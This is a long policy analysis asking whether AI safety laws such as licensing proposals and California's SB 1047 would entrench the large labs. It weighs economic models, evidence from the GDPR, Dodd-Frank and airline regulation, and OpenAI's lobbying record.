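Investors may also hesitate to fund a startup if they can't tell what a future law will require. If the startup would be worth $100 million under a mild law and nothing under a harsh one, a 20 percent chance of the harsh law lowers its expected value to $80 million. An incumbent with large revenues can pay for its own research without having to persuade investors.

This is plausible, but evidence that it has kept investors away from AI is hard to find. It is also an odd reason to oppose a clear law. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) observes that in industries where technology changes quickly, regulation can create the predictability that long-term investment needs. Defeating one bill doesn't reassure an investor who expects another next year. The objection is stronger against vague laws and against laws that differ across the fifty states.

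### Which firms have reason to worry?

Startups that build applications on other companies' models are the most vulnerable to fixed compliance costs, but a size threshold can exempt them. They would rarely need approval for a frontier model, since they don't train one. A law could still hurt them indirectly if it drove open-weight models off the market, because they would lose a cheap alternative to the labs' products.

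The main danger for open-weight developers is a duty that continues after release. Fixed costs and vague standards also hurt the smaller open-weight developers. Would-be frontier labs can afford the paperwork, but they have more to lose from long delays and from officials who trust only companies they already know. Uncertainty could affect all three groups, especially those that depend on outside investors.

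Accelerationists usually argue that safety rules hurt ten-person startups, but many startups are the labs' customers, as Amodei said of Anthropic in his reply to Sacks. To protect a frontier lab from competition, a rule has to stop other frontier labs or open-weight developers, and a $5 million compliance bill would stop very few of them. Licensing delays and recall duties are more likely to do so.

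### What economic models predict

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents one of several mathematical models of AI safety rules. In it, a "generalist" company builds a general-purpose AI model, and a "specialist" company adapts it for some use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then bargain over how to share the revenue, the generalist invests in the AI model, and the specialist adds its own improvements. If either company walks away, both get nothing.

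In the simplest version, revenue rises in step with the safety of the final product, and each further improvement in safety costs more than the one before. Laufer and colleagues' formulas give the following results if the companies split the revenue equally and every other quantity is set to 1:

| Rule | Safety of the final product | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
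| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Generalist must reach 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the middle row, a weak rule backfires. Without a rule, the generalist does half of the safety work because a safer product earns it more. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can do nothing and let the specialist pay for all of it. The product ends up slightly less safe, and the specialist loses nearly all of its profit. This can happen only if the required level is below what the companies would have reached anyway, which is a real possibility when regulators base a standard on existing practice.

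Rules that bind both companies avoid the problem. Each would be better off if both invested more, but without a law neither can trust the other to do so, because the specialist does better by cutting back once the generalist has invested its share. A law lets each rely on the other. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies openly ask for regulation, an explanation that doesn't involve shutting anyone out.

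That is a useful alternative to the bootlegger story, but it can't refute it, because the model contains no rival generalists or newcomers for anyone to gain by keeping out. The model is more awkward for a16z's position that governments should regulate harmful uses and leave AI development alone. In the model, a weak rule on uses enriches the big developer at the expense of the small company that builds on its technology.

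Laufer and colleagues' finding that safety rules can backfire depends on their assumptions. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider that sells to several competing firms, and finds that a minimum standard for either the provider or the firms never reduces total investment in safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of safety costs, competition and bargaining. Very strict rules can still drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and considers only everyday failures, such as toxic language or bad legal advice, so the results provide little evidence about rules meant to prevent catastrophes.

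A rule can also hurt the incumbent and still leave the public worse off. Xu and colleagues examine a law that forces an established developer to disclose everything that would help others build on its model. Customers can then switch to a newcomer more easily. But the incumbent may have been charging a low fee to get customers used to its product, and it will raise the fee if it can no longer hope to keep them. The harm can disappear when customers can take what they have learned to a rival's model. The disclosure in this example also goes well beyond the safety reports California requires.

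Jagadeesan and colleagues address market entry most directly. In their model, an incumbent and a newcomer each choose how to split their training data between performance and safety. The public and regulators watch the incumbent more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard, which lowers its performance somewhat. The newcomer can therefore match the incumbent's performance with less data, and even an incumbent with unlimited data can't keep the newcomer out forever.

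The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as its safety standard approaches the large lab's. With parameter values chosen to resemble language models, halving the gap between the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, and by about fifteen once the gap is small. So a rule that binds only the largest labs makes entry easier, and extending it to everyone removes that advantage. But the newcomer wins its customers with a less safe model, and Jagadeesan and colleagues warn that this can lead to a race to the bottom on safety.

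## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated?

Economists have measured how several large regulations affected competition, and the one they have studied most is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. Enforceable since 25 May 2018, it limits how firms of every size collect, store and share data about people in the EU. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The largest technology companies lobbied to weaken the law, so any advantage it gave them was a side effect rather than capture, but its effects can still show whether a costly rule favors big firms.

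### Google and the website suppliers

Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these suppliers often receive data about the site's users. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018, using software that visited each site as if from France. Within a week of the GDPR's compliance deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, and sites mostly kept the big ones. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time.

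To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each supplier's percentage share of the market and added up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000. The score for all suppliers rose from 146 to 171, as if a market of about 68 equal firms had shrunk to about 58. The changes in the four largest categories varied a good deal:

| Type of supplier | Change in concentration after 1 week | After 27 weeks |
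|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |

By the end of the year the effect had mostly disappeared outside advertising. Johnson and colleagues trusted the first week's figures more, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and there was no unaffected group of sites to compare them with. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have stopped worrying. Enforcement might have made the effect last longer.

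The big suppliers gained here because their customers preferred them, possibly as the legally safer choice. This differs from the usual complaint that small firms can't afford to comply. The result may not hold in other markets. Yang (2025), in *Data rule hanging over platform competition*, found that the GDPR made the social media market less concentrated up to 2020 but had a very weak effect afterwards.

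### Apps and investors

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) reported much larger effects in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of apps disappearing each quarter rose from about 100,000 to 600,000 around the GDPR deadline. They concluded that the GDPR drove out about a third of all apps and cut the number of new ones by 47 percent.

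The first of those conclusions is doubtful. Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, pointed out that Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store at about the same time, and that the number of apps in Apple's store hardly changed at the deadline. Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group to settle the matter. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 percent of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did between 37.7 and 50 percent of apps from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either a purge by Google or a law that affected developers everywhere would produce that pattern. The privacy law could explain why apps that asked for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear as those that did not, but Google was also removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

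The fall in new apps is harder to explain away, because it happened in Apple's store too. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already built.

The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3.3 percent of usage, so large developers can't have picked up many customers from them. The apps that never launched may be the bigger loss. Nobody can reliably predict which apps will succeed, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the number of launches.

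Investors became more cautious as well. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS (2021), whose journal published the study, monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1 percent relative to those in the United States, and by 30.3 percent for companies less than three years old. This comparison can exaggerate the loss, because an investor who moves one deal from the EU to the United States widens the gap by two. But Jia and colleagues found similar results when they compared the EU with the rest of the world.

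A later study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), found a relative decline of 19.2 percent in funding rounds with American but no European investors, in European industries that rely heavily on data. Foreign investors would have had more trouble judging what the new law meant for a startup. These two studies are the best evidence that a new law can deter investors.

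For companies already in business, the costs look smaller. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms were storing 26 percent less data relative to the American ones. From this, Demirer and colleagues estimated that the law had raised the cost of using data by 22 percent. Data is a small part of most firms' spending, though, so total production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The cost of data rose less for larger firms, as accelerationists would predict. The estimate leaves out multinational companies and any effect on innovation.

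News websites did not suffer much either, although many of them depend on advertising that uses personal data. *Does privacy regulation harm content providers* (Lefrere, Warberg and colleagues, 2026) found that European and American news sites survived at similar rates and that the European ones kept producing as much new content, although they had fewer page views per visitor. The GDPR seems to have discouraged new companies more than it damaged existing ones.

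### Dodd-Frank and the missing banks

Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He argues that the big banks co-opted it, and points out that the banks the government considered too big to fail in 2008 are now much larger.

The largest American banks have grown, but much of that growth came before the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. In 2008 JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, Bank of America agreed to buy Merrill Lynch, and Wells Fargo agreed to buy Wachovia. Most of the long rise in the five largest banks' share of American bank assets also came before 2010. Dodd-Frank placed its toughest requirements on banks with more than $50 billion in assets, a threshold that Congress raised to $250 billion for most purposes in 2018. The big banks may still have gained something from the law, but it can't be the main reason for their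 size.

The collapse in the number of new banks is better evidence for Andreessen. *Where Are All the New Banks* (Adams and Gramlich 2014, figures updated in 2016) reports an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, and four in total from 2010 to 2015.

Adams and Gramlich, two Federal Reserve economists, estimated how local conditions, interest rates and regulation affected how many banks opened in each county, then predicted how many would have opened if regulation had not changed after the crisis. They estimated that at least 75 percent of the decline would have happened anyway, because the economy was weak and interest rates were very low. Low rates are especially hard on a new bank, which has no older loans still earning a higher rate. Existing banks also largely stopped opening branches in new areas, even though the extra rules for new banks did not apply to them.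 Adams and Gramlich could not separate the effect of regulation from other things that changed at the same time, so the remaining 25 percent is not an estimate of the damage regulation did.

Later events cast doubt on their explanation that low interest rates were the main obstacle. Rates rose above 5 percent in 2023, but bank openings did not recover. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 banks a year opened from 1960 to 2006, and fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. It attributes the recent decline mainly to technology. A large bank can now serve customers in a distant town through a phone, so there is less reason to start a bank there. The paper finds that regulation also reduced the number of new banks, but had a smaller effect.

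This evidence isn't conclusive. Jones and colleagues had only 64 years of national data, and many other things rose along with spending on information technology over that period. They measured regulation partly by counting pages in the Federal Register, which covers rules for the whole economy. One could reasonably think that regulation has kept out more banks than they estimate. But neither study supports blaming Dodd-Frank for most of the decline.

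### An airline regulator that let nobody in

Stigler's example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, is a stronger one for accelerationists to cite. The board kept out new trunk airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, until Congress deregulated the industry in 1978. Between 1950 and 1974, it received 79 applications to enter the scheduled airline business and approved none.

Passengers paid higher fares as a result. The board had no power over airlines that flew only within one state, and in the 1970s those airlines charged roughly half as much between Los Angeles and San Francisco as airlines under the board charged for similar distances in the East. This is about as clear an example of capture through entry barriers as there is, even without direct proof that the airlines brought it about.

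But for most of this period the board did not regulate safety, which the Federal Aviation Administration took over in 1958. When the board lost its control over entry and fares, the safety rules stayed, and a new airline still had to satisfy the FAA before it could carry passengers. Many did so within a few years, and flying continued to get safer. The airline industry is therefore the best example of a regulator shutting out competitors, but it also shows that newcomers can enter a market with strict safety rules.

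### Do small firms pay more?

Studies of single industries can mislead if people pick the industries that suit their argument. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) covers most of the American economy from 2002 to 2014. It uses data on the jobs people do to estimate the share of each workplace's wage bill that goes to complying with government rules. The average was 1.34 percent.

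According to the first step of the accelerationist argument, that share should be highest in the smallest workplaces and fall steadily as they grow. Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic found instead that it rises with size, peaks at around 500 employees and then declines. One likely reason is that many laws exempt small firms. Medium-sized companies therefore bear the heaviest relative burden, because they have outgrown the exemptions but are not yet large enough to spread the cost.

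Compliance costs may affect who starts a company. In *The Failure of Free Entry* (2019), Gutiérrez and Philippon studied American industries over about 40 years. New firms used to enter an industry in greater numbers when investors valued its existing companies highly. This is how competition should work, because high valuations suggest there are profits to be made. The relationship weakened after the late 1990s and eventually disappeared. They found that regulation and lobbying could explain the change, but technology could not. They also found that regulation slowed the growth of small firms relative to large ones, particularly in industries that lobby heavily.

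That is the strongest general evidence on the accelerationist side, but Goldschlag and Tabarrok (2018) reached a different answer. In *Is Regulation to Blame for the Decline in American Entrepreneurship?*, they compared industries with more and less federal regulation and found little sign that regulation had caused the decline. Both sides have to reduce thousands of different rules to a single number for each industry, which could easily hide a few rules that keep newcomers out among many that don't.

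### Generic drugs and offshore oil

A change in the rules can also open a market without making the product less safe. Before 1984, a company that wanted to sell a cheap generic copy of an approved American drug often had to pay to repeat the original maker's trials. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let the company rely on the existing evidence of safety if it could show that its copy delivered the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. Generics went from about a fifth of American prescriptions to about nine in ten.

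In other industries the rules failed because they were too weak. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling platform exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling but also collected the government's income from it, so it had a reason to keep the oil flowing. According to Third Bit's blog post *Regulatory Capture*, a federal investigation found that the agency had accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from the companies it regulated, and had rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency and divided its work among three new ones.

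The gifts that the agency's staff accepted show that the regulator was much too close to the industry, and the likely result was corrosive capture. They don't show that the staff caused this explosion. Nobody has accused the agency of using safety rules to keep small oil companies out of the Gulf.

Weak regulation also preceded Dodd-Frank. Third Bit attributes the 2008 crisis partly to regulators who failed to challenge financial products that banks had lobbied to keep out of their reach. Andreessen's account begins with Dodd-Frank, which followed the crisis, so it leaves out the harm from the weaker rules that came before.

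### From millions of firms to a handful of labs

Demirer and colleagues cite an estimate that the GDPR affects more than 20 million firms, whereas a law on frontier models might cover five or ten. If that law exempts smaller companies, as California's SB 53 does for its main requirements, the evidence on small firms' compliance costs barely applies. The finding that costs peak in medium-sized workplaces is more relevant, since a company that has just crossed the threshold could be in a similar position.

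What happened to the website suppliers could happen in AI even with an exemption. Suppose a hospital can buy an AI system from a large lab that has to publish its safety framework or from a newcomer that doesn't. The hospital might choose the large lab because that choice would be easier to defend if something went wrong. The exemption would then hurt the newcomer it was meant to help. The effect would probably be stronger if the law made customers responsible for the systems they chose, much as the GDPR made websites responsible for sharing their visitors' data.

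The venture capital studies are harder to apply. A startup that plans to train frontier models is counting on revenue that would eventually take it over the threshold, so its investors have reason to care about the law from the start. But computing power is a much larger cost, and Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, call it the industry's most significant bottleneck. If few new labs appear after a safety law passes, it will be as hard to separate the law's effect from that of computing prices as it was to separate Dodd-Frank's effect from that of low interest rates and online banking.

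Measuring the effect of AI rules may be harder, because Johnson and colleagues could watch 27,000 websites and there are only a few frontier labs. If one lab gave up a year after a law took effect, no statistical test could show whether the law was responsible. People would have to look at more direct evidence, such as how many companies applied for permission to train a model, how many the regulator refused and how long the others waited.

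Airline licensing is a warning, but licensing does not have to close a market. American banks also need the government's permission to open, and from 1960 to 2006 an average of 185 a year received it. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airlines' fares and routes as well as licensing them, which gave it a reason to see a cheaper competitor as a threat to the system it managed. An AI regulator that judged only safety would have less reason to turn newcomers away. But bank regulators deal with thousands of banks, while an AI regulator would hear mostly from the same few labs and might come to share their view of who can be trusted with a powerful model.

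The Minerals Management Service may be the closest parallel, because its failure had little to do with how many companies it regulated. One badly managed well was enough to cause the Deepwater Horizon disaster. An AI regulator could also become too close to the few labs it oversees and miss a serious danger at one of them, even if the law kept no competitors out.

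## Were the licensing proposals of 2023 a bid for protection?

On 16 May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful AI models. Accelerationists were understandably suspicious, because OpenAI had the leading model and licensing is one of the few rules that could keep a new frontier lab out of the market. Andreessen published his essay on Baptists and bootleggers the following month.

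### What Altman asked for

Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and asked whether AI tools should need one too. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 118-037*. Graham then suggested an agency that could put a company out of business by taking away its licence, and Altman agreed.

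Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three specific reforms. Altman wanted an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model would have to pass before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run all this, Altman offered to send recommendations, and a company that helps choose its regulator's staff has a considerable advantage.

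The licence would not have covered anything OpenAI was selling at the time. Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted it for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most tasks, and "not for what these models are capable of today". When Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the law should draw the line, Altman said the law must not "stop the innovation from happening with smaller companies, open-source models, researchers". He said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computation used in training, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. Developers below the threshold, he said, could work under "a different framework".

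Altman went further when Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency. He replied that the regulatory pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google", according to *Transcript*, a rush transcript of the hearing (Hendrix, 2023). One danger he named was a burden that OpenAI could handle but a smaller company couldn't.

Altman raised the accelerationists' main objection himself and proposed an exemption to meet it. The exemption would have helped OpenAI's competitors less than it seems to, though, because the companies most likely to take its customers were those about to catch up, and they would have needed a licence as soon as they did. Altman also said the computation threshold might have to fall as algorithms became more efficient, which would mean that developers with less computing power needed licences too.

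If Congress had set the licensing threshold just above GPT-4 and left it there, OpenAI would have needed the agency's permission to release a stronger model, but it could have kept selling GPT-4 while it waited. Open-weight models passed GPT-4 within about two years, so their developers would later have needed permission to publish them.

Readers who suspect a bid for protection can point to Altman's answer to Senator Cory Booker, who was worried about a few companies controlling AI. Altman expected only a small number of companies to build the most advanced models. He saw "benefits and danger" in that, the benefit being that the government would have fewer companies to watch, and added that consumers needed a choice. A regulator might well agree that fewer labs are easier to supervise, which is a reason to worry about how it would treat new ones.

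### Other plans that year

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, published its own plan later that month. It endorsed a new agency and licences for the most capable models. It also wanted licences required for the data centres that run them, a business in which Microsoft was already one of the largest companies. Its president, Brad Smith, compared the scheme to a driving test.

IBM disagreed. Its witness at the May hearing, Christina Montgomery, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI and told Graham that she didn't think a new agency was necessary. She conceded that some tools might need a licence, and later told Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised agency. IBM could have paid for a licence as easily as OpenAI, so if licensing simply favoured big companies, IBM should have been keener. But it was not a leading builder of frontier models and had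 less to gain from protecting them. Before the hearing, Stability AI, which released open models, sent the Senate a paper on their importance for competition, according to beSpacific's *Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing*.

The most careful case for licensing came in July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and some means of enforcement, which might include a licence to release a frontier model and possibly another to develop one. They saw a case for a development licence because someone could steal a model before release, and because companies often use their models internally first. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other regulation looked inadequate, and that requiring it for the models of 2023 could burden developers more than the danger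 warranted.

Seven of the paper's 24 authors, including three of the six main contributors, listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Readers who suspect the proposal was self-interested will find that suggestive. But Anderljung and colleagues also warned that regulators who know less than the companies they oversee are at risk of capture, and that even expert regulation can make incumbents more powerful, which "should be actively combated". They suggested subsidies to help smaller developers comply, independent expertise, and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they have regulated. None of this guarantees that a licensing agency would stay independent, but people who wanted only a barrier to entry would have had little reason to include these warnings and safeguards.

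Anderljung and colleagues also quote Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, who wanted a licensing system that would stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. Matheny had no AI products to protect, yet he, not Altman, spelled out the part that would have hurt open-weight developers most. The public also seemed sympathetic to licensing. The paper cites one poll in which 52 percent supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, and another in which 70 percent did.

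In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, announced a framework for a law that would require companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models to register with an independent body. The body would run a licensing system and could audit applicants. The senators gave GPT-4 as an example of such a model, so their law would have regulated a product that Altman had wanted to exempt. The framework also called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to prevent capture.

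Several of the Baptists recognized the danger of capture in 2023, although Andreessen describes them as naive. The scientist Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman and supported creating an agency, told Welch that one risk was regulatory capture, in which "we just keep out the little players" and achieve nothing else. Blumenthal said at the same hearing that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger". He also warned that the companies would outmaneuver an agency without enough scientific expertise.

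### Yandle's reading

In Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, Yandle argued that Altman's plan could give OpenAI a first-mover advantage, because the company would help write the standards that everyone else would have to meet. He compared the plan to Elizabeth I giving printing rights to a member of the printers' guild to try to control what people published.

Yandle was more cautious about motives than Andreessen. He allowed that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic" and asked who could know. He was worried about the continuous cooperation with AI companies that governments were starting to favour, rather than about licensing. This cooperation included "sandboxes", where companies try out new products alongside officials. Yandle feared that the companies would learn what their competitors were developing and start to behave like a cartel. He preferred fixed rules that left each company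 to respond to the market on its own.

He identifies a real incentive to seek protection, but that doesn't show Altman was seeking it. One way to test the idea is to look at how OpenAI responded when governments proposed other rules, and whether it kept supporting licensing.

### OpenAI in Brussels

In June 2023, five weeks after the hearing, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. The dates of the lobbying are less damning than the headline, which made it look as if Altman was asking for regulation in Washington while his company fought it in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports that OpenAI's staff first met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September, eight months before Altman testified. The company was then selling GPT-3 and an image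 generator, and had not yet released ChatGPT.

OpenAI's main concern was the Act's "high risk" category, which carried strict duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight. One proposed amendment would have put a system in that category if it produced text or images that people could mistake for human work. OpenAI argued that this would unintentionally cover its products, and that labelling AI-generated content would be enough. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment. It gave developers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, such as assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material.

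Some of OpenAI's requests were sensible. It wanted to update a system quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment first, and it didn't think an AI that drafts job descriptions should count as high risk. But Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now told Perrigo that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures and then objected when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. OpenAI said it had sent the paper because policymakers asked for it, and that it supported the EU's goals.

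Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use, and not on the often larger companies that build general-purpose systems. A large lab can therefore gain at the expense of smaller companies by weakening a law, as in Laufer and colleagues' model.

In the same month as his Senate testimony, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon took that back and said the company had no plans to leave.

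### "Disastrous"

Congress did not pass a licensing law. When Altman next testified, on 8 May 2025, the hearing was about how to beat China at AI. *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* (Goldman, 2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. Asked how harmful it would be for America to follow the EU and create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, Altman said "I think that would be disastrous", according to a transcript from Coconote.

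In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the blogger thezvi attributes that answer to Altman and contrasts it with his position in 2023. The question was loaded, since hardly anyone will defend heavy-handed regulation, and the EU's Act does not require companies to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Altman could have disliked the process he was asked about and still favoured a lighter licence. But his own plan had also been a form of prior approval, with "specific tests that a model has to pass before it can be deployed", and he could have said that he still wanted something like it.

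Other parts of the hearing show the same change. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to set standards for AI. Executives from Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud company CoreWeave said yes. Altman answered, "I do not think we need it", but added that it could be helpful, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*. He accepted that there would have to be "some guardrails" and wanted an approach like the one America had taken to the internet.

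Altman was not the only executive to sound different. Tech Policy Press reported that all four executives urged a hands-off approach. Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the committee, claimed in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four had agreed that heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous. If Cruz's summary is right, that includes Microsoft's Smith, who had compared licensing to a driving test two years earlier.

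### Which explanation fits?

If OpenAI wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, it gave up surprisingly easily. The law firm Pillsbury lists four senators, from both parties, who supported a federal AI agency at the 2023 hearing, and Microsoft also supported OpenAI's position. A company seeking protection would have had good reason to keep pushing, or at least not to tell the Senate that prior approval would be disastrous. Altman also testified in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, which weakens the charge that he wanted licensing for personal profit, though OpenAI's investors would still have profited from a protected market.

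An accelerationist could reply that the barrier had lost its value by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open-weight model that January, and an American licence would have slowed OpenAI without stopping DeepSeek. That is plausible, but if supporting and opposing a licence both count as evidence of a bid for protection, we can't tell from Altman's public statements whether he was making one.

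Perhaps Altman wanted to look responsible while avoiding any rule that would bind his company. This fits what happened in Brussels fairly well. OpenAI resisted strict duties on products it was selling and supported them for products it had not yet built. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute made the same complaint about OpenAI's calls for regulation in general. But Altman's proposal was unusually specific for an empty gesture. He agreed that an agency should be able to shut his company down, in front of senators who seemed ready to create one. If he was bluffing, he risked Congress adopting the proposal.

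He may also have meant what he said and then changed his mind. He had already told Welch in 2023 that regulation might slow American companies and let China get ahead, and that worry, which he stressed in 2025, could have grown as Chinese labs improved. But in 2023 he had also argued that licensing would become necessary as models became more powerful, and by 2025 they were much more powerful. By his own reasoning, the case for a licence should have become stronger, unless he had come to think that the danger was smaller or that a licensing agency wouldn't work.

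Zvi's main guess is simpler and may be the best explanation. He thought Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the political mood, which had changed a great deal between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 senators compared AI to nuclear power and wanted an agency, and Altman supported one. In 2025 they wanted to win a race, and he warned them against slowing down. By 2026 Axios found the leaders of the big labs, including OpenAI, calling for regulation again. Altman could have been sincere throughout, since someone with mixed feelings about regulation can honestly stress different ones to different audiences.

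Whatever Altman's motive was, the American proposals don't count as regulatory capture under Wei and colleagues' definition, because they never became policy. The EU is a better candidate, because lawmakers there dropped an amendment after OpenAI objected to it and added an exemption that Leufer said closely matched the company's wishes. These changes would be corrosive capture if they harmed the public. But Google and Microsoft were also lobbying for looser rules, so it is hard to know how much OpenAI's seven-page document mattered.

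## Who backed and who fought California's SB 1047, and what does that show?

California nearly adopted an AI safety law with real penalties, while Congress never came close to passing a licensing law. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill, SB 1047, the following February. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Accelerationists called the bill regulatory capture, meaning that it would protect the largest AI labs, but most of those labs, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, opposed it.

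### What the bill required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) and used computing power worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many operations.

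The bill set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the full set of duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. From 2027, a state agency could change the operation thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, which would rise only with inflation.

The bill required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and publish a safety protocol explaining how the developer would test for dangers. Before releasing the model, the developer had to run those tests and add safeguards. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined this as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500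 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from crimes an AI committed largely by itself; or other comparably grave harm. Every year the developer had to hire an outside auditor and send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance. It also had to report any safety incident within 72 hours. The bill did not require developers to get government permission to train or release a model.

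The attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. A lab that had spent $1 billion on computing risked a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation. These fines applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. But the attorney general could ask a court to stop a violation before any harm had occurred.

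### What the amendments removed

Earlier versions of the bill gave the state more control. Under the June version, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), a new agency called the Frontier Model Division would have written safety standards, charged developers fees, accredited auditors and adjusted the cut-offs for computing operations. From 2028, developers would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

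Requiring a company to get a certificate before it can release a model is much like requiring a licence, although the committee insisted that this was not a licensing regime. A newcomer could have lost months waiting for an auditor.

The final bill had neither the certificate nor the Frontier Model Division. Audits became a yearly check instead of a condition of release. The state's Government Operations Agency took over writing audit rules and adjusting the cut-offs, subject to approval by a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. The bill had previously required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that they now had to take "reasonable care", the most common standard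 in existing liability law.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as it stood but would do so if the legislature made all of its proposed amendments. It got some of them:

| Anthropic's request | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, but another agency kept some of its powers |
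| Drop the duty to publish uniform prices for AI models and computing power | Dropped |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Before any harm, enforce only basic duties such as honesty | Partly adopted: fines narrowed, court orders still possible |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million |
| Let the state raise the size threshold but not lower it | Not adopted: the state could move the operations cut-off either way |
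| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Not adopted: 72 hours |
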